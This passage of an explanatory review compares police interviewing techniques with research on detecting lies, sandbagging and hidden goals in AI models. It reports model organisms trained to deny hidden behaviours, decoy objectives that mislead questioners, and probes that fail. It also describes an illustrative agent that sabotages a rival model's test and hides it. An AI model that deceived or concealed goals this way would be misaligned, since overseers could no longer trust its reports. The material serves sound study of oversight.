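The researchers compared two similarly worded instructions to answer truthfully from then on. The detector predicted much more lying after the first (76%) than after the second (17%), which they count as a success. But the lying rates they report are 1% after the first and 28% after the second. Either they swapped the figures or the detector got this case wrong.

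Even with a high AUC, a questioner has to choose what score counts as a lie. The right cut-off was different in some of the experiments, and finding it requires examples already labelled as true or false. GPT-3.5 is also far behind the models of 2026, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### People questioning two AI agents

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people at an Italian-language science festival could find a lying AI by questioning it. Each player acted as a detective and could ask each of two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 up to four questions about a fictional offence. One copy was told in its prompt that it had committed the offence and could lie, while the other was innocent and had to tell the truth. Both were told in their prompts that the detective would permanently shut off whichever AI he found guilty.

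The guilty agent could tell the truth whenever that suited it, so the game allowed partial truths. In a case about stolen bank passwords, its prompt told it to change the subject "without directly lying" if the detective asked what it was doing at nine o'clock. The innocent agent also had something to hide, an embarrassing system shutdown that evening, which it was supposed to mention only if the detective asked about the time in question.

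Players finished 415 games and identified the guilty agent in 235 of them, or 56.6%. This is better than guessing, but close to the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found for people judging whether others were lying. Asking more questions did not clearly help: players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time.

Players directly accused an agent at least once in 37% of games. They were right in 50.6% of those games, compared with 60.2% of the others. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players who made accusations had already settled on a suspect, and that the accusation let the agent give a convincing denial. A simpler explanation may be that both agents were prompted never to reveal their role, so an accusation used up a question and was unlikely to get anything but a denial from either. The difference could also be due to chance, since a test on the published percentages gives a p-value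 of about 0.06.

Asking about specific facts of the case, such as times and access logs, did not help either. Players who did so were right 52.8% of the time, and the others 59.5% (p is about 0.17 by the same calculation). This result does not count against the strategic use of evidence, because both agents had the same case file as the player. The guilty one could fit its story to everything the player knew, as human suspects do after early disclosure. A test of this technique would have to give the player evidence that the agents did not know about, such as an extra access record.

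Most players asked both agents much the same questions, as an officer might with two suspects in separate rooms. Players who identified the guilty agent did this only slightly more than players who failed to, and the difference was not significant. Unlike accomplices who claim to share a story, these agents had no common account on which they could contradict each other.

The guilty agent answered in a different style from the innocent agent. It used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the innocent agent. It also asked the detective questions three times as often, and its answers were slightly shorter (70.7 words versus 75.1). A formula combining these signs with the number of trailing dots identified the guilty agent in 75.6% of games. Choosing the agent that used fewer words was correct in 60.8%.

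The researchers tested the formula on games they had not used to fit it, so the main objection to the formulas in the dispute over the cognitive approach does not apply to the 75.6% result. But every game used the same model and one of a few prompts, all of which told the guilty agent to divert certain questions. The strongest sign in the formula was asking the detective a question, which is an obvious way to do that. The formula may therefore have detected obedience to that instruction, and it might fail on a guilty agent given a different instruction.

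### Reasoning length as a counterpart of mental load

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. They produce text in small chunks called tokens, so the token count measures the length of the reasoning. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) treat this count as a counterpart of mental load. Because people take longer to lie than to tell the truth, the researchers expected models to reason for longer before lying. A questioner can sometimes get the count even when the reasoning is hidden. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI gave developers the exact number of reasoning tokens but not the raw text.

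The researchers gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions. Some asked the model to apply a rule, some asked about facts such as how most people define fraud, and some asked what a person ought to do. For each question, the prompt told the model to play someone who always tells the truth, someone who always says what is false, or someone who answers without regard for truth. The models followed the first two instructions at least 96% of the time, and the researchers left out the exceptions.

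| Model | Reasoning before truthful answers, compared with lies | Reasoning before truthful answers, compared with answers given without regard for truth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% shorter | 9.4% shorter |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% shorter | 51.8% shorter |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% shorter | 75.3% shorter |

GPT-OSS therefore reasoned about twice as long before a lie as before the truth, and Qwen about three times as long. Gemma gave 28.4% of its answers without any reasoning when told to be truthful, and 5.8% when told to lie. The table's figures for Gemma exclude these answers.

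Morales and colleagues expected models to reason least when answering without regard for truth, because they would not need to work out the truth and then suppress it. Instead, Gemma and GPT-OSS reasoned about as long as they did before lies, and Qwen reasoned 29% longer. Suppressing the truth therefore cannot fully explain the extra reasoning.

Some of the extra reasoning may have gone into understanding an odd instruction. Developers train models to be honest, and Qwen's reasoning sometimes mentioned that the liar role might be a test of its safety rules. The prompt also asked for careful thought in every case, which conflicts with answering without regard for truth. A model that hides a goal without being told to has no odd role to work out, so its reasoning might not be longer, but there is some evidence that it would be. Morales and colleagues cite an analysis by Taylor and Bergen in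 which four models reasoned for longer when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to.

These averages are not yet enough to detect lies. The researchers compared truths and lies about the same questions, which each model answered many times. Someone questioning a model usually has one answer and no truthful version to compare it with, so long reasoning might mean a lie or just a hard question. For example, a model might use 200 tokens to answer an easy question honestly and 600 to answer a hard one. If lying doubles both, a lie about the easy question takes 400 tokens, fewer than an honest answer to the hard one.

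Even slight variation between questions could hide a lie when the difference is as small as Gemma's 10%. On factual questions, Gemma's reasoning was not significantly longer before lies than before truths. Morales and colleagues did not test whether the count could identify individual lies.

The experiment did not test omission, because a model that has to choose a wrong option cannot mislead by leaving something out. It also did not test imposed cognitive load, because the researchers measured how much the models reasoned but did not give them extra work.

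### Telling a model that records exist

According to the theory behind SUE, a guilty suspect who thinks the interviewer already has evidence will admit what that evidence shows. An experiment in *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bears on this idea. After eight AI models had played criminals in a text simulation, the researchers showed each model a log of its actions and asked multiple-choice questions about it. One question listed three actions from the log and asked whether the model had produced them.

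The researchers kept the log the same but varied what else they told the model. In some versions, they claimed that a user had carried out the model's plans in the real world. In a stronger version, they added that investigators had complete records, including surveillance data and the user's statements. In other versions, they told the model that responsibility depended on whether the user or the model had formed the plan.

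Six of the models never refused to answer, and they acknowledged all three actions in 88% to 100% of runs whatever the prompt claimed. Their remaining responses were denials or partial acknowledgements. The exceptions were two models from Anthropic. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 91.8% of runs without any added claim, and in every run when the prompt claimed real consequences. It refused in the same way when the log came from another model, so its refusals were not evidence of its own actions.

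Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted strongly to the added claims:

| What the prompt claimed | Runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged all three actions |
|---|---:|
| Nothing extra | 87.5% |
| Responsibility is at stake | 34.8% |
| A user carried out the plans | 33.0% |
| A user carried out the plans, and records exist | 16.1% |
| All of these | 6.2% |

Sonnet's refusals, which include responses in an unusable format, rose from 4.5% with no extra claims to 73.2% with all of them. Denials and partial acknowledgements combined rose only from 8.0% to 20.6%, so Sonnet mostly stopped answering and seldom denied what was in the log.

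Sonnet became less forthcoming when told that records existed, the opposite of what the theory predicts for a suspect who still hopes to look innocent. But the questioning differed from SUE in important ways. The model saw the log before the first question, so it had nothing left to conceal about the listed actions and only had to read the log correctly to answer accurately. The added claims about a real user and real records were also bluffs.

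For another question, Tang and colleagues counted an answer as an acknowledgement if the model said it had decided on the actions by itself. But they had assigned it the criminal role and told it that it must propose even harmful actions, so a model that attributed the actions to its instructions would have been at least partly right.

The researchers also asked the models whether the claim about a real user was credible. When the prompt mentioned records but not responsibility, DeepSeek-R1 called the claim credible in 94.5% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 87.2%, yet both still acknowledged their actions. Sonnet hardly ever called it credible, but this is weak evidence for the versions of the prompt in which it mostly refused to answer. Accepting the claim therefore does not explain which models stopped acknowledging their actions. All eight models date from 2025, and later ones may respond differently.

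### Whether a model playing a liar is lying

By Hartwig's definition, an actor who claims on stage to be the king of Denmark is not deceiving anyone, because the audience knows he is playing a part. A model told to "Role play as a liar" may be in the same position, since the researcher expects a false answer and the model is doing what the researcher asked.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define lying differently in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They compare a model's statements with what it says as its default assistant, the helpful character that developers train it to adopt. By this standard, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. They use this definition because a user receives the same false information whatever part the model is playing.

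This definition works for facts about the world but is hard to apply to goals. To establish a model's default belief, the researchers ask it the question several times when it has no incentive to lie, and keep the question only if the answers are correct. They can't do this check for questions about a model's goals, because nobody knows the correct answers. A model that always hides a goal would give the same false answer each time, and the researchers would record that answer as its belief.

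Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as the default assistant and some as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They used the answers to test eight existing probes, statistical tools meant to detect lies from a model's internal activity. When the true answers came from the default assistant and the false ones from the characters, most probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.94. But the probes could have achieved this by detecting which prompt the model had received.

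The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers under the same character's prompt. The score of one probe, which analyses the model's internal activity while it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33, well below chance. Several other probes also got worse, though one stayed at 0.90.

A further test suggests that many probes confuse truth with obedience. The researchers asked, for example, for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. Almost all the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on data that included examples in which obedience and truth conflict. It scored 0.98 with both kinds of answer under the same character's prompt.

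Detectors that rely on questioning could have the same weakness. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained theirs on lies told under prompts to lie and truths told under prompts to be honest, so the detector may have learned to recognise a model playing a liar. They reply that it also worked on models that had learned to lie through training and were not instructed to lie. But the researchers cued those models to lie by giving them the name of a character who had always lied in the training examples. The close link between the detector's score and the model's later lies also fits the idea that the detector recognises the role.

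This makes failures in these experiments more informative than successes. If a model won't admit a lie it told on instruction, a direct question is unlikely to expose one it has a reason to protect. If a method succeeds, researchers still have to check that it can separate true from false answers given under the same prompt. They could use the festival game transcripts for this check, because the guilty agent was free to mix truth with lies. Candussio and colleagues compared guilty agents with innocent ones, but researchers could also label each of the guilty agent's answers as true or false and see whether it hedged more when it lied.

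## Experiments questioning AI systems trained to hide something

A model prompted to lie may only be role-playing. To imitate a guilty suspect more closely, researchers build the secret into the model through further training, called fine-tuning, and then question it without instructing it to lie. A model deliberately given a known hidden behaviour or goal so that researchers can test detection methods on it is called a model organism. It resembles a volunteer who has taken the wallet in a mock crime, because it already has something to hide when the questioning starts.

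The volunteer, however, remembers taking the wallet. Researchers cannot assume that a model knows what they trained it to do.

### Whether the model knows what it denies

A false denial is a lie only if the model believes the opposite. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why this is hard to establish, using the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, would act differently if he expected his opponent to see through the bluff.

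A model trained to deny a goal may have learned only to answer "no" to a certain kind of question, in which case a detector has no lie to find. Training can also change what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise.

Teaching a model to deny something also gives it a tactic it might not have worked out alone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested models that had to report on a trade and would lose the gains if they named a non-public source. Some prompts gave only this motive, while others also spelled out concealment as a tactic. Spelling it out raised the preference for concealing by about 48 percentage points in a Gemma model and 24 in a Qwen model. Skilled denial by a model trained to hide something is therefore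 weak evidence of how a model with only a motive would behave.

Cooney and his colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute examined seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family was trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in tests, but its makers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If a lie detector fails to flag such a model, the reason may be that the model wasn't lying.

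### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained their own organisms from two models that write out their reasoning, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Combining each model with seven hidden behaviours gave 14 possible organisms, but they excluded one because it did not lie consistently enough. One organism assumes that the user is a woman and adapts its answers accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. Others invent academic citations about AI safety, promote themselves over rival models, or praise the work of anyone who seems to be a researcher at the AI company Anthropic.

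For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a prompt that described it and told the model to deny it. They collected the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions, had another model edit them, and trained the organism on the edited responses with the prompt removed. They discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. In a typical denial, the organism reasons that it knows the user is female and should not admit it, then says it has no such information.

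The organisms might have learned to write this kind of reasoning without holding the belief. To check, the researchers gave some of them new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used their learned gender in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. An earlier organism from another team did so in 49%. Even a model that fully held the belief would not score 100%, because it could do many of the tasks without assuming a gender. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. These results are better evidence of belief than a denial alone.

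### From instructed lies to trained ones

The researchers asked each organism directly about its hidden behaviour and about things it had no reason to hide, such as whether it knew the user's age. They then tried four ways to tell the lies from the honest answers.

One method used GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge, which read the conversation and the organism's written reasoning and rated how likely it was that the organism had lied. Two others were probes of the organism's internal activity. The Apollo probe measures this activity while the organism gives its answer. The did-you-lie probe, which the researchers devised, measures it when the organism answers yes or no to whether it lied in its last message. The fourth was the unrelated-questions detector that Pacchiardi and colleagues had developed.

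The researchers also tested all four methods on lies about trivia that models were instructed to tell. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 0.50 is chance.

| Method | Lies on instruction | Lies after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge reading the written reasoning | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

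In the column for instructed lies, the judge's two figures are its separate scores on the two Qwen models, and the other figures are medians. These medians do not match well with the paper's separate scores for the other methods. For example, the did-you-lie probe scored 0.88 and 0.93 on the two models. Every method did worse on trained lies, whichever set of figures is used.

Across 31 models of different sizes, all four methods detected instructed lies better when the lying model was more capable. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not test whether the same holds for trained lies. The fall in the table shows that a method's success with one kind of lie does not guarantee success with the other.

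The judge's 0.82 is partly a result of how the researchers chose their lies. The judge reads a model's reasoning, and they kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. The test therefore left out cases where a model hid something without writing it down. The judge also needs reasoning to read. It scored only 0.53, even for instructed lies, on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta that does not write out its reasoning first.

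Cooney and colleagues could hardly have avoided this problem. Researchers cannot prove that a model is lying without first detecting what it really believes, so they can only test detectors on lies that some method already exposes.

The other methods failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the prompt about the user's gender, without further training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance. These two methods seem unsuited to this kind of lie, whether instructed or trained. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so its lower score on the trained models probably comes from the training.

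The fall also comes partly from the cut-off for calling an answer a lie, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary conversations. With trained lies, the Apollo probe still had an AUC of 0.75, so it tended to score lies higher than honest answers, even though its classifications at that cut-off were barely better than guesses. A better cut-off might recover some accuracy, but finding one requires labelled lies.

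Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has this goal". In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported in *Telling FIBS* that measurements of internal activity can distinguish one model's false denial of a hidden goal from another model's true denial of the same goal.

### Models that confess to what they do not have

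Cooney and colleagues found that an ordinary model may also admit to a hidden behaviour, so a model's "yes" may not be enough for a questioner to do without a detector. They put their questions about four of the hidden behaviours to Llama 3.3 70B, which had not been trained to have any of them. It falsely admitted to each behaviour on 17.5% to 20% of 40 questions. The two Qwen models, before any such training, did so on 0% to 2.5%.

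Some of Llama's admissions may be partly accurate, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations. But this does not easily explain why it admitted just as often to a hidden policy about animal welfare.

The likelihood ratio used earlier for the wallet also measures how strongly a "yes" here suggests that the model has the trait. The study does not give the rate at which models with the trait admit it when asked these questions, so the table below assumes rates of 50% for a fairly open model and 10% for a model trained to deny it. It also assumes a 20% chance, before the question is asked, that the model has the trait.

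| Rate of false admissions | Chance of the trait after a "yes", if 50% of true cases are admitted | Chance of the trait after a "yes", if 10% of true cases are admitted |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% (Llama, three traits) | 38% | 11% |
| 17.5% (Llama, one trait) | 42% | 13% |
| 2.5% (Qwen, highest rate) | 83% | 50% |

At Llama's rates, a "yes" from a model trained to deny the trait would be evidence against the trait, because models without it would say "yes" more often. If the false-admission rate were exactly 0%, a "yes" would be proof of the trait, but no false admissions in 40 questions is compatible with an actual rate of up to about 7%. At 7%, a "yes" would mean a 63% chance of the trait in the more open model and 26% in the other. A "no" from a model that denies well is weak evidence: with Qwen's 2.5% false-admission rate and 10% true admissions, it lowers the chance of the trait only from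 20% to about 19%.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that the case in the last column is realistic. An organism built on Llama 3.3 70B had a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers asked it a set of yes/no questions, including 11 for which a truthful yes would have been an admission. It said yes to three of the 11, while ordinary Llama, without the hidden goal, said yes to four. The organism also falsely said that it had a secret objective to take over the world.

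On 11 questions about sandbagging, ordinary Llama gave three false admissions, while Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI gave none. Eleven questions are too few to show that ordinary Llama confesses more than the model organism, but nothing in the results suggests that a confession helps to tell the two apart. Many published model organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, so some tests of direct questioning may have failed because that model reports badly on itself.

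### Training a model to report its own goal

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make admissions more frequent without also increasing false ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them, but it always replied honestly when the user then asked whether the answer was true. None of the conversations mentioned hidden goals.

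The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, each with a secret goal in the prompt and strict instructions not to reveal it. In one task it had to book travel for a conference while secretly favouring American Airlines, despite the higher price. In another it organised a day trip while sharing someone's location with an outside address. In the other two it played a tutor, with the goal of getting the user's email address in one and passing on a suspicious link in the other. Because these goals came from the prompt, the experiment is more like those on instructed lies than a test of model organisms.

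After each task, the researchers asked the model the same four questions in the same order. The model first had to choose between a statement that it was trying to complete a secret objective and a statement that it was not. Next it had to finish a sentence beginning "My secret objective is". It then had to say whether there were other details, and finally what they were.

This order worked better than starting with open questions. When the researchers removed the opening choice and just asked what the secret objective was, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer. Li and colleagues think the model tends to stay consistent with an early honest answer. Their sequence reverses the funnel used in an SUE interview, but here the questioner has no evidence to protect.

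The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted to having a secret goal when it had one, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of interrogations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real goals admitted with the share of admissions that are true, was 0.98 out of 1. Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal, so it scored 0. The researchers divided each goal into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least five of ten repeated interrogations. They recovered 28% to 100% of the details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from ordinary GPT-4.1.

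The results depended heavily on what the model was trained to admit. When the researchers trained it to acknowledge wrong answers but not to give them, the four questions recovered no details. In another version, they used questions so hard that the model was confident in its wrong answers. Training it to admit these errors hardly helped, but training it to report what it believed restored much of the effect, even though those reports were factually wrong.

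The training also made the model follow its system instructions less often when a user contradicted them (61% of the time, compared with 72% before). It may therefore have confessed partly because it had become worse at following instructions to keep a secret. Li and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect, but say that a proper test would need goals that the model can confess without disobeying anyone.

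### The decoy objective

A suspect who realises that denial has failed can still admit to something harmless, such as having moved a wallet out of his way. Li and colleagues gave the model the same option. Before the questioning, they added an innocent second objective to its prompt, designed to explain any suspicious actions, and told the model to cite this decoy if it accidentally revealed that it had an extra aim.

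This tests partial truths, which the 0.98 score does not. A model that admits to a secret objective and then describes the decoy has answered the first question correctly, so a questioner who counted only admissions would record a success. She would also need to check whether the objective the model described is the real one.

In three of the four tasks, the fine-tuned model revealed as much about its true goal with the decoy as without it. It mentioned the decoy in 10% to 32% of interrogations, depending on the task. Someone who asked only once might therefore have heard the decoy, but over ten repetitions, answers revealing the true goal outnumbered those mentioning it.

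The result was weaker when Li and colleagues used the fine-tuned model only as an auditor, which took over the conversation and answered the questions after ordinary GPT-4.1 had done the task. A developer might prefer this arrangement because it leaves the working model unchanged. The auditor still detected most hidden goals (an F1 of 0.90), but it was no longer robust to decoys across the tasks, and the researchers could not explain why.

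Some services let a user write the beginning of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Decoys reduced the recovery of true details more when the questioner used this method to force an admission. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, without fine-tuning, the method recovered every detail of the secret goals when there was no decoy. With a decoy, recovery of the true details fell by 40% to 48% in three of the four tasks, and the model mentioned the decoy in nearly every interrogation. It often added invented details to the decoy, although it sometimes became honest at the end.

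The comparison between the two methods is imperfect because, even without a forced beginning, Claude disclosed up to 40% of the details and GPT-4.1 disclosed none. Still, Claude's answers show that a model under pressure can confess fluently to the wrong thing.

### Self-reports about trained-in goals

Li and colleagues warn that their method may not work on a goal that a model acquired in training, because the model might pursue it without being able to describe it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed this harder case in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have different known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They attached the add-on to 56 other models that had been trained not to confess their hidden behaviours, and 50 of them gave at least one correct description.

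The add-on was less successful with the organism that had the reward-model goal described above. Over 100 general questions, this organism admitted to 16 of the 52 biases it exploited, compared with two without the add-on. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, the goal that linked all 52. The add-on had only learned to report separate behaviours, which can explain the omission without assuming that the model was protecting its goal.

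Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that another team had secretly trained to underperform. These models mentioned something like underperformance in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for models that did not underperform. Such a report is therefore about twice as likely to come from a response by an underperforming model. If an investigator initially put the chance that a model was underperforming at 20%, one report would raise it only to 34%. The reports also failed to describe the specific behaviour correctly.

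### Models that withhold facts

All these secrets were artificial. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. When asked about these topics, the models often refuse to answer, change the subject, leave out key facts or say something false. They occasionally answer correctly, which is good evidence that they have the information.

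The researchers wrote 90 questions, compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model's answers, and checked those facts with a different model. They asked each question ten times and recorded whether the answers mentioned, contradicted or omitted each fact. This measures omission directly, which few experiments on human suspects do.

Several indirect ways of asking recovered more facts. The researchers had a model continue ordinary text instead of replying in a chat, wrote the beginning of its answer for it, or preceded the question with examples of truthful answers on other subjects. Fine-tuning on general honesty, with no sensitive material, also helped, raising the share of facts recovered over ten answers from 26% to 73% in one small model. The text-continuation and example methods also worked on three much larger models. No method eliminated false answers.

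Some of these methods probably work by disrupting the concealment, without making the model more honest. Putting examples of unrelated small talk before the question also made answers more truthful, as did fine-tuning on ordinary chat. The reason hardly matters to a questioner who only wants the facts, but success with censored topics does not show that a model will be candid about other topics.

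Casademunt and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers. When the researchers attributed the answers to another model, the censored models spotted falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored one. They also asked two models directly whether their last response had been inaccurate or biased. The larger model did fairly well but raised more false alarms, while the smaller one answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

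These researchers could tell what was missing by comparing the answers with a list of the withheld facts, which were public. Someone asking a model about a hidden goal has no such list, so they cannot tell whether a fuller answer contains more of the truth or more invention.

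## Which techniques could be adapted to asking an AI about its goals

With the strategic use of evidence (SUE) technique, an officer can test a suspect's account using just one piece of evidence that he doesn't know she has, even if she doesn't know everything he has left out. Someone could question an AI system about a hidden goal in the same way. A goal here means an outcome that the system's choices tend to bring about in many situations, whether or not the system can describe it.

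### What could serve as held evidence

Strategic Use of Evidence (SUE) works on suspects who know what they did, want to appear innocent and don't know what evidence the interviewer has. An AI system may not meet these conditions. For example, a fresh copy of a model usually has only its training and the text it is given, so it cannot remember what another copy did. To ask a model about its actions, the interviewer has to continue the conversation in which the model acted or give it the transcript.

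Logs of those actions are the most obvious evidence, but a model may assume that its developer logs everything. It can then admit what the logs contain and give an innocent reason, as human suspects do when shown the evidence early. It is better to hold back evidence that the model cannot see in its own conversation, such as how often other copies took the same action when given the same task.

Developers can also put copies of an AI in staged situations and change one detail at a time. For example, they might find that the copies recommend a product more often when it carries the developer's name. An interviewer can then use this evidence when questioning another copy that hasn't seen it. That copy probably has the same tendency because it had the same training, but its instructions or circumstances may differ.

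An interviewer could also use probes, which measure a model's internal activity. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that probes can detect sabotage as well as false denials. But on models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65 at best, so a probe reading is weak evidence. The interviewer also can't list the innocent explanations for a reading, as she can for a fingerprint, because nobody fully knows what the probe responds to. She can use a reading to choose what to ask about, but if a denial conflicts with it, that doesn't reliably show that the denial is false.

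### An interview about a hidden goal

In an illustrative case, a company asks an AI agent to test three language models for its customer service and recommend one. The agent recommends the model from its own developer, and an interviewer suspects that the agent has a goal of getting its developer's models chosen. She has read the agent's log, which contains a command that cut a rival model's time limit from 60 seconds to 10 before the test. She also knows that in 200 staged comparisons, other copies of the agent often made such changes against rivals, but seldom did so when researchers swapped the models' names.

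She first lists the innocent explanations for the command. The agent may have wanted to save money, followed the company's instructions, copied a default setting or made a mistake.

The interviewer first asks the agent for a free account of the whole comparison, from its first step to its recommendation. If the agent leaves out the time limit, this means little, because any summary leaves out most settings. She then asks what settings it used for each model, whether they differed, whether cost affected how it ran the tests, what the company had told it about them, and whether it had noticed any mistakes. To hide her interest in the settings, she mixes in equally detailed questions about the prices and the test questions.

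An agent that shortened the limit to save money has several chances to say so. If it replies that all three models ran under the same settings, it has contradicted the log. If it also says that cost played no part and that it noticed no mistakes, it cannot easily claim later that it was saving money or had made a mistake.

She now discloses the evidence in steps, asking for an explanation in a neutral tone after each one. She first says that she has information about how one of the tests ran, then that the three models did not all run under the same conditions, and then that one had less time than the others. Finally, she quotes the command from the log. Before she mentions the staged comparisons, she asks whether the agent would have chosen the same settings if the models' names had been swapped. Her last question is about something she has no evidence on, such as whether the agent has favoured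 its developer's products elsewhere in its work for the company.

Li and colleagues had more success starting with a fixed choice than with open questions. The interviewer can try both orders by copying the conversation as it stood at the end of the task and interviewing each copy separately.

She can also reveal the log to some copies at the start of the interview and to others at the end. An honest agent should explain the time limit in much the same way in both cases. If the agent mentions the limit only when it has already heard about the log, the disclosure probably caused the difference. A police officer cannot run this comparison, because she cannot erase a suspect's memory of his first interview.

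A concealing model will try to guess what evidence exists and give an account that covers it. Suppose that the interviewer holds five items and the model guesses each of them with a probability of 0.7. These numbers are also illustrative. If the guesses are independent, the probability that its account covers all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

It therefore has an 83% chance of leaving at least one item uncovered. But guesses about evidence are seldom independent. A model that suspects complete logging will guess everything in the log at once. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it suspects thorough monitoring, in which case it guesses each item with probability 0.9, and a 40% chance that it does not, in which case the probability is 0.4. The average for each item is still 0.7, but the chance of covering all five rises to

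0.6 × 0.9⁵ + 0.4 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.36

If the model guesses all the items or none, the figure is 70%. Five lines from one log may therefore be hardly better than one line, so the interviewer should take evidence from different sources.

The existing experiments on AI systems provide little information about this technique because the agents in both the festival game and the *VirtualCrime* experiment saw the evidence before the questions began.

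### Unexpected questions and separate copies

A language model can improvise a plausible answer to almost anything, so a question it has not prepared for should cost it little.

An interviewer could question fresh copies of a model separately, as she would two people who claim to have had lunch together, because the copies cannot confer. But agreement between copies is weaker evidence of honesty than agreement between people. People who improvise a lie usually invent different details, while copies of one model share the same tendencies and may make up the same answer.

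In a more promising version, the interviewer asks what the agent's professed goal implies for unfamiliar choices. Suppose the agent says it only wants the best model for the company. The interviewer asks which model it would recommend if a rival's were slightly better than its developer's and nobody would ever check, or whether it would report a flaw in its developer's model after the company had signed the contract. An agent hiding another goal will probably give the right answers. The interviewer then puts other copies of the agent into those situations, without mentioning the interview, and sees what they do. The questions don't have to be hard for the agent to answer, because its answers are predictions that she can check against the copies' behaviour.

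Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, tested unexpected questions on agents with hidden goals. The agents wrote posts and comments for communities modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some had secret instructions to promote a product, push a political agenda, extract information such as passwords or spread spam. A program called Bot-Mod read one post or comment and then asked its author up to three questions:

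- an unexpected question about how the agent had come to write it
- a request for details that could be checked, such as the links it had shared
- a confident claim that the agent was serving some outside goal, which it could correct.

The claim comes from the Scharff technique, named after Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War who gave prisoners the impression that he already knew most of their story.

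Bot-Mod considers five intentions an agent might have, four malicious and one harmless, and uses a language model to calculate how probable the agent's answer would be under each. It then updates the probability of each intention with a form of Bayes' rule, as in the wallet example, without judging whether the answer sounds honest.

The program caught about 53% of malicious agents from their writing alone, as calculated from the published scores. With the questions, it caught 67%, but false alarms rose from 6.6% to 9.1%. In communities that were not involved in setting up the program, the questions raised the share it caught only from about 57% to 58%, but cut false alarms from 12.2% to 7.0%.

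Al-Lawati and colleagues also measured what each question contributed, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines detecting malicious agents with identifying their goal. In the familiar communities, the score was 0.610 without questions and 0.736 with all three. It fell to 0.692 without the unexpected question and to 0.683 without the Scharff claim. Dropping the request for checkable details made no clear difference (0.729), but Bot-Mod analysed only the wording of the answers and did not look up the links, so this did not fully test the request.

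The agents used small models with about seven or eight billion parameters, and their goals came from prompts. Bot-Mod also had a list of possible intentions that included the true one. An interviewer looking for an unknown goal has no such list, and Bot-Mod would match that goal to the nearest intention on its own list.

*PICon* (2026), a system for questioning AI agents that play fictional people, looks for contradictions by asking for one name after another. An agent that claims to have a job must name the company, its manager and the office location. This is a useful way to collect claims to check, but the questioner's instructions are to assume that the identity is false and to treat hedging and vagueness as signs of fabrication. An interviewer who likewise assumed that a model's stated goals were false could mistake an honest model's uncertainty for concealment.

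### Mental load, opposing arguments and accusation

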